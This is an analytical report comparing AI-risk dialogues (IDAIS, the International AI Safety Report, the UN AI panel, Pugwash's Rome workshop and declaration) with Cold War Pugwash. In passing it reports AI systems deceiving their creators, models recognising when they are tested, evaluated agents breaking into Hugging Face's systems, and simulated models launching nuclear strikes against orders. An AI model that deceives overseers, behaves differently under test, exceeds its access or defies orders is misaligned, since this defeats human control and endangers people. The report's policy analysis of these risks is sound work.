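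In March 2024 the scientists wanted to prohibit systems that deceive their creators or enable cyberattacks, but their later statements show that developers either crossed these two red lines or came very close. By July 2025 the scientists were documenting deception, and by April 2026 they were reporting that some advanced systems could carry out cyberattacks that used to take specialists weeks. The group responded by proposing ways to limit the damage.

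### The Cold War comparison

The signatories in Beijing drew the Cold War comparison themselves, writing that cooperation between scientists and governments had then "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" and that humanity needed to coordinate again. Their historical claim is fairly safe because it does not name Pugwash and credits governments as well as scientists.

Writing in Noema after the Venice meeting, Nathan Gardels described IDAIS as an "exchange across divides" similar to Pugwash. Like many others, he gave Pugwash generous credit for arms control treaties. He also called the Venice recommendations the first consensus between leading Eastern and Western scientists on regulating AI as a global public good. The Beijing group had agreed on red lines six months earlier, so the main new element was the idea of a public good, which benefits every country no matter who pays for it. Gardels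 had a stake in the event because he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted it.

Gardels draws the comparison because he sees the same split in both cases between the scientists who created a technology, who fear it most, and the people who expand it for profit or power. He thinks money and national rivalry have given control to the second group, and that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside have the moral weight to correct this. But the signatories in Venice included a researcher at Anthropic and the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. "Disinterested" doesn't describe them well, and their presence doesn't fit his picture of scientists set against companies.

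IDAIS closely resembles Pugwash in form. It lists 19 signatories for its Oxford statement, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai, including some of the organisers' own staff. These numbers are close to the 22 scientists who met in 1957 and the two dozen Chehadé wanted. Some participants also keep returning. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Gillian Hadfield, a governance scholar, signed all four statements. Repeated contact of this kind eventually won over Soviet scientists on missile defence.

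IDAIS resembles Pugwash less in its subject matter. Pugwash scientists argued about weapons that their own governments were pointing at each other. IDAIS participants have mostly discussed dangers that threaten both countries from outside their rivalry, such as an uncontrollable system or a terrorist with a capable model. London is the clearest case. Guest and colleagues had named cyberattacks as an example of the military topics to avoid, but the London group managed to discuss them by concentrating on attackers who don't work for any state. This focus makes agreement easier, but it doesn't address what the American and Chinese governments will do with the same tools.

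### Evidence of influence

There is good evidence that the dialogues gave participants access to policymakers. The Shanghai group presented its statement to senior officials and technology executives, and the Venice group discussed its proposals with policymakers, including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. Officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines, but this is the organisers' own description, and officials can easily express enthusiasm to eminent visitors. In describing its first four meetings, IDAIS cites no law, policy or company commitment that followed from them.

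Some participants also have institutional links to government. The founding chairman, the chairman and the director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence all signed the Beijing statement. Guest and colleagues describe the academy as a quasi-governmental, state-funded organisation that builds its own advanced models. A senior executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator and the head of Singapore's AI safety institute both signed in Venice. These connections make influence plausible, as Soviet scientists' links to the Kremlin did. But they don't establish that anyone used them, or whether any ideas passed from the dialogues to these institutions or the other way.

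If the Pugwash method depends on people who go home and persuade their own side, IDAIS is better equipped to use it in China than in America. None of its first five meetings took place in the United States, and the organisers' accounts mention sessions with officials in Beijing and Shanghai but none in Washington. The Chinese developers Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun each had someone among the signatories of the first four statements. Of the leading American companies, only Anthropic had an employee on the lists, although an adviser to xAI signed in Shanghai. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had nobody.

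### Objections

Critics could object to the membership of such a group, because the organisers choose whom to invite and the signatories already share a concern about extreme risk. Guest and colleagues favour this kind of selection and advise inviting people who want to solve the problem. They ask for a range of opinion about the other country, but not about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics could also point out that nearly all the signatories of the first four statements work in China, North America, Europe or Singapore.

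The meetings can fairly be defended on the grounds that Pugwash also invited its participants, and that a small group which first had to settle whether the danger exists would never get to the remedies. That defence doesn't cover every use people make of the statements. When Bengio and Yao agree on a red line, they show that worried scientists in both countries can accept the same words, but not that scientists in general agree. Their agreement therefore gives a government that doubts the danger no particular reason to change its mind.

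A second complaint is that the focus on extreme risks leaves out harms that are already common, such as surveillance and biased decisions. Guest and colleagues reply that a meeting covering every harm would treat each one superficially, and that other dialogues can address the rest. The series' record supports them, since its narrowest statements have been the most useful. The London statement listed actions governments could take against two kinds of misuse, while the Oxford statement, which had the broadest subject, was mainly an appeal. The omission of military AI is harder to excuse, given that people compare the series with Pugwash. Avoiding the topic may have helped the series survive years of poor relations between the two countries, but other forums will have to discuss it.

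IDAIS also has no power over companies, just as Pugwash had none over governments. Pugwash's defenders would say that its purpose was to persuade. The IDAIS organisers have at least brought company executives to the meetings. But Pugwash scientists had to persuade a few leaders, whereas IDAIS has to reach several competing companies in at least two countries. The IDAIS scientists seem to have concluded that persuasion won't be enough. In Venice they wanted states to make testing mandatory, and in London a legal compact. Their proposals now depend on governments, above all the United States and China.

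### What the two governments agreed in 2026

China Daily reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations that September. Xi Jinping then visited the White House. According to China's account of the talks, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told President Trump that the two countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse.

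During the visit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session due in November, and agreed to create a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term.

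On 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that when Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was still no public statement explaining who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

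These agreements resemble the IDAIS proposals, but the evidence here does not show that IDAIS led to them. The Venice group had asked for incident reporting, and the London group had asked for national testing capacity and shared warnings, singling out the United States and China. The sentences announcing the dialogue and the channel mention neither IDAIS nor scientists. The announcement also followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics, and officials could easily have thought of a hotline themselves, since the idea dates from the Cold War.

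The two governments no longer need scientists to open a line between them, as Pugwash's unofficial meetings once did, but official talks leave many of the meetings' other jobs undone. An alert channel reports an accident after it has begun, while the red lines and early-warning thresholds are meant to stop a developer beforehand. A president who is reluctant to add guardrails is unlikely to have his officials explore such limits. Scientists who represent only themselves can work out what the limits would require without committing either government to accept them.

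They could also help with the channel itself. Before either side can report a serious incident, both need to know what counts as one, for instance whether a model's escape from a test counts even if it causes no damage. Guest and colleagues point out that some AI safety terms differ slightly in meaning between English and Chinese, and that a shared glossary seems to have helped the two countries cooperate on nuclear security. IDAIS already publishes its statements in both languages, so its participants have some practice at this.

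## Government-backed scientific reports and Pugwash's own work on AI

On 2 November 2023, two days after the first IDAIS meeting, the governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support a report on what scientists knew about the most advanced AI. That became the International AI Safety Report, and the United Nations has since created a scientific panel with a broader remit. Neither is the AI Pugwash that Chehadé and others wanted, although Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and both involve Chinese and American experts. In both, experts summarise the state of scientific knowledge for governments, which is a different job from the one Pugwash did. Pugwash itself has also taken up AI, mainly because of how AI could affect nuclear weapons systems.

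### The International AI Safety Report

As host of the summit, Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the report, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). A team of academics would support him, and countries that attended the summit would send representatives to an advisory panel. The report's first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

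More than 30 people write the report, according to its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The government nominees on the advisory panel give only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. Britain still has a large role because its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

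China is listed among the countries that nominated someone to the advisory panel, but the United States and Russia are not. Many Americans take part as writers or senior advisers, but only as individuals. This is a reason to doubt that the report will bind the two leading AI powers to a common view of the facts.

The first edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second leaves these out and concentrates on risks from the most capable general-purpose systems, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. It covers what the systems can do and might do by 2030, then the risks, then ways of managing them. The risks include cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and effects on jobs and human autonomy. The second edition reports that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed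 before release. This matters especially for the early-warning thresholds that the IDAIS scientists proposed. The edition also reports that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most such efforts remain voluntary.

AI changes so quickly that an annual report soon goes out of date, so the team also publishes shorter updates between editions. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* describes a November 2025 update on how companies and researchers manage risk.

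### How an assessment differs from a Pugwash meeting

Pugwash's committee invited the participants to its conferences, although the Soviet government controlled which Soviet citizens could go. A government chose the chair of the Safety Report, and other governments choose many of its reviewers. Officials are probably more likely to pay attention to the report than to any scientists' statement, because a government will find it harder to dismiss a report that its own nominee has read in draft. But governments had to want the report before anyone could write it, while scientists could meet at Pugwash even if their governments weren't interested.

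Another difference is that Pugwash conferences ended with recommendations, while the Safety Report contains none. Bengio makes his elsewhere. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he asked for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and a common definition of AI incidents with a shared system for reporting them. He has also signed IDAIS statements that propose red lines. By keeping his proposals out of the report, he makes it easier for governments that dislike them to accept his summary of the evidence, though some will surely read the summary in light of the proposals.

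The largest difference is that reviewers of the Safety Report only comment on a text. Nobody asks a Chinese and an American scientist to argue in private about what each country should give up, or to go home and try the idea out on their own officials. Private arguments of this kind helped change Soviet scientists' minds about missile defence, which a better summary of the science probably would not have done.

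An assessment could still have helped in the test ban talks, where American and Soviet experts interpreted the same seismic data along national lines. If both sides had first accepted a common account of what instruments could detect, they would have had less to argue about. The Safety Report could help IDAIS or official talks in the same way.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they would serve for three years in a personal capacity. Pugwash participants also take part in a personal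 capacity.

No more than two panel members can have the same nationality. The United Nations' *Panel Members* currently lists two from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel also includes employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whom Chehadé's condition of independence would have excluded. The UN instead requires members to disclose their interests.

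Having members from many countries doesn't guarantee that they have access to their governments. The Iranian member, for example, teaches at an American university. The Chinese members look better placed, since one directs a large laboratory in China and the UN describes the other as a link between research and high-level policymaking.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, in time for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The report covers seven subjects, including the economy, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel will present its next annual report in New York in May 2027.

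The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also published two short briefs. The first, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (September 2026), dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In it, Bengio explains that researchers had long identified three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. All three were present in the incident. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not consider the uncertainty reassuring.

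The second brief, in November, was about how countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel pointed to narrow systems for specific tasks and to openly available models that countries can adapt with local data. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and this comes fairly close to doing so. But developing countries can use this advice, and neither IDAIS nor the Safety Report offers much of it.

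Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Oweke thinks climate and biodiversity science show that a body can meet both needs, but that it loses its authority if it fails to balance them. The UN has tried to protect its AI panel by giving UN officials no power to review or approve the findings.

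It has also restricted the panel to non-military AI. This limit matters more for a comparison with Pugwash than any detail of the panel's membership, because it excludes the subject Pugwash existed to discuss.

### Whether Pugwash was the model

Neither Bengio nor the governments behind the two bodies are known to have cited Pugwash as a model. The British government presented the Safety Report as part of the commitments made at Bletchley Park. The UN traces its panel to the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement, and to an earlier advisory body's proposals.

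Bengio says in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC inspired the report, and Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) repeats this. The report also resembles the IPCC's work much more closely than it resembles Pugwash, since in both the report and the IPCC's work, governments ask experts to assess existing research.

Bengio did not name Pugwash on two occasions that gave him a good opportunity to do so. The first was in September 2024, when he co-sponsored the Manhattan Declaration, in which 21 researchers and policy experts, several of them Chinese, called for global scientific cooperation on AI. Mila (2024) published the full text, which lists ten principles and refers to the UN and the Safety Report. The other was his Security Council speech, in which he recalled that humanity had managed catastrophic risks before.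 His closest remark is in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’*, where he says that countries have a rational interest in an AI agreement, as they did in managing nuclear risks. He was speaking there as a researcher rather than as the report's chair, and he was discussing deals between states rather than meetings of scientists.

Slaughter and Chehadé published their essay three months before the Bletchley summit and gave the IPCC as an example of the kind of hub they wanted. The timing allows for some influence, but nothing shows that officials took the idea from the essay, and they could easily have thought of the IPCC themselves. The organisers of IDAIS also hoped that their first meeting would inform the summit, but Britain announced Bengio's appointment only two days after that meeting, so it had probably settled the matter beforehand.

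The documented connection between these efforts is an overlap of people. Bengio convened the first IDAIS meeting with Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who are all senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing, is also a senior adviser. Two other senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. These people may well carry ideas from one effort to another, but the overlap could also arise because few famous AI scientists are willing to discuss extreme risks.

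### Pugwash's own programme

Pugwash treats AI as one of several technologies that could upset relations between armed states. Pugwash's *Science and Security* mentions it alongside quantum technology, synthetic biology and others. The programme that covers them has one named staff member, who also works on another project about the effects of nuclear war. Apart from a notice of that person's appointment, Pugwash's website lists three activities under AI, all concerning nuclear weapons: a webinar, a workshop and an assembly of Nobel laureates. Hinton spoke at the webinar, which Pugwash's *Autonomous Armageddon* describes as being about putting AI into nuclear weapons systems.

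The work grew out of an assembly at the University of Chicago on 14–16 July 2025, which Pugwash hosted with the university's Existential Risk Laboratory, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and the Outrider Foundation. According to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts organised it. The panel discussions were off the record, but participants then signed a public declaration.

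Only one of the declaration's recommendations deals with AI. The signatories asked states to talk more about the technology's scientific, legal and military implications. They also asked nuclear-armed states to keep meaningful human control over nuclear weapons, to give leaders more time to check information before acting on it, and to require at least two people for any decision to use nuclear force. Elsewhere, they urged China, Russia and the United States to forgo massive investment in missile defence, much as American scientists had urged their Soviet colleagues at Pugwash in the 1960s.

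According to a Nature article that Pugwash quotes, informal discussions like those between American and Soviet scientists no longer take place to the same extent. Karen Hallberg, Pugwash's secretary general, said she was most worried by the tendency towards competition, in science as well as in international relations. An assembly of laureates can draw attention to the decline in informal discussions but can do little to reverse it, because the Cold War conversations depended on a few people who met repeatedly and had access to their governments.

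### The Rome workshop

Pugwash came closer to its original format on 13 July 2026, when it brought 20 specialists to Rome for a day. The group was about the size of the first Pugwash conference and came from computer science, physics, law, geopolitics and industry. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports a range of views and says it is not a consensus statement. It gives the participants' fields but not their countries, so it is hard to tell whether the workshop brought together people from rival countries.

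Much of the discussion was about human control. Governments often promise to keep a person "in the loop", meaning that someone must approve what the machine recommends. The workshop found this insufficient. If an AI system selects the information and frames the options, and the person approving the result has only a few minutes to choose, that person controls very little. Real control would require people who understand the system, can get a second opinion from another source, and have the time and authority to say no.

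The report also considers how AI might help arms control, such as by analysing satellite images or identifying possible nuclear tests. This could supplement inspections, which were the sticking point in 1963. But better surveillance can also make things worse, because a state that learns exactly where its rival keeps its missiles may be able to destroy them as well as verify a treaty, and the rival has to allow for that. The specialists therefore warned against treating arms control as a way to collect information. They saw its purpose as making states more predictable to each other.

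Their practical suggestions included better authentication of orders, limits on unannounced software updates, and agreements not to attack nuclear command systems. They also listed an AI security summit, an international standard-setting organisation and a global industry association for AI safety as options. They thought rules should apply to the weaponisation and use of AI, and advised against trying to regulate all AI development.

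### The Rome Declaration

The next day a much larger meeting opened at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome. Pugwash was one of the organising partners. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counts more than 200 participants, including 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations. According to Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended as well. On 16 July the participants issued the Rome Declaration. The text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), has six principles:

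1. Disarming the next arms race. Governments, AI developers and researchers should share the benefits of AI and show restraint in its most destabilising uses.
2. Responsible development. Developers should publish the principles that guide their models and be liable if the models don't follow them. Nobody should start fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, without the means to monitor it and, if needed, halt it.
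3. Responsible use. An automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and states should adopt a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. Nuclear states should check how vulnerable their forces are to manipulation by AI.
4. Responsible governance. Governments, companies and international organisations should make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible, using verification and rigorous evaluations. The participants also support the UN's scientific panel.
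5. Responsible leadership. Young people should have the education and the opportunities to deal with nuclear weapons, AI and other catastrophic threats.
6. Nuclear disarmament. States should negotiate the complete elimination of nuclear weapons on an agreed timetable, and meanwhile lower alert levels and allow more time for decisions.

The declaration ends with the best-known line of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". The declaration's second and fourth principles go well beyond nuclear and military systems. A slowdown of frontier AI would affect companies that have nothing to do with weapons, and recursive self-improvement is a concern about AI itself.

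Pugwash helped to organise the assembly, whose participants wanted to slow down frontier AI, but it does not appear to have adopted this broader agenda itself. The specialists at its workshop had advised against it three days earlier, though their report is not Pugwash policy either. Pugwash's own projects still deal with nuclear and military issues. Its account of the assembly, *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, describes the meeting's purpose as addressing the combined risks of AI and nuclear weapons, and the passage it quotes from the declaration is about arms races.

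Clarke also reports a statement from late July in which more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI research. The statement resembles the fourth principle, but there is no sign that the assembly prompted it. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose value would depend on whether governments turned it into rules. The declaration is also the only clear connection between Pugwash and the UN panel, which already existed when the assembly supported it.

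### AI researchers and arms control

People inside the field have also argued for involving AI scientists in military questions. In June 2026 Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, published *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a position paper for one of the main machine learning conferences. They cite simulations in which language models, acting as national leaders, escalated conflicts and sometimes launched nuclear strikes against orders. Newer systems have since replaced the models tested, but the paper's argument rests mainly on a problem with verification.

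Nuclear inspectors can measure physical things. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement can show whether an AI system will behave dangerously in a crisis. Researchers who study models' internal workings cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Diplomats can't solve this problem alone, so Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role. One of their suggestions is to monitor the computing power used for military AI, if research shows that it is a good guide to the risk.

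Fujimoto and Benz mention Pugwash only briefly in the paper, as a "famous example" of scientists helping to reduce the role of nuclear arms. In the same paragraph, they mention the IPCC as a model suggested by another writer. They don't propose a new Pugwash or say who should attend the forums they call for.

Fujimoto and Benz disagree with the Rome specialists about how much can be done before verification improves. The workshop report recommends agreeing on basic norms early, even if nobody can check compliance, and above all on the norm that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz concede that arms control without credible verification may do little for security, and they cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning. Pugwash's admirers count that treaty among the organization's successes, but after decades of negotiation it still has no formal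 verification system. The workshop's approach is reasonable for a rule that each nuclear power has its own reasons to keep, since no leader wants to hand the decision to a machine. It would work less well for a limit on military AI that a state could gain by breaking. For that kind of limit, the researchers' technical work would have to come first.
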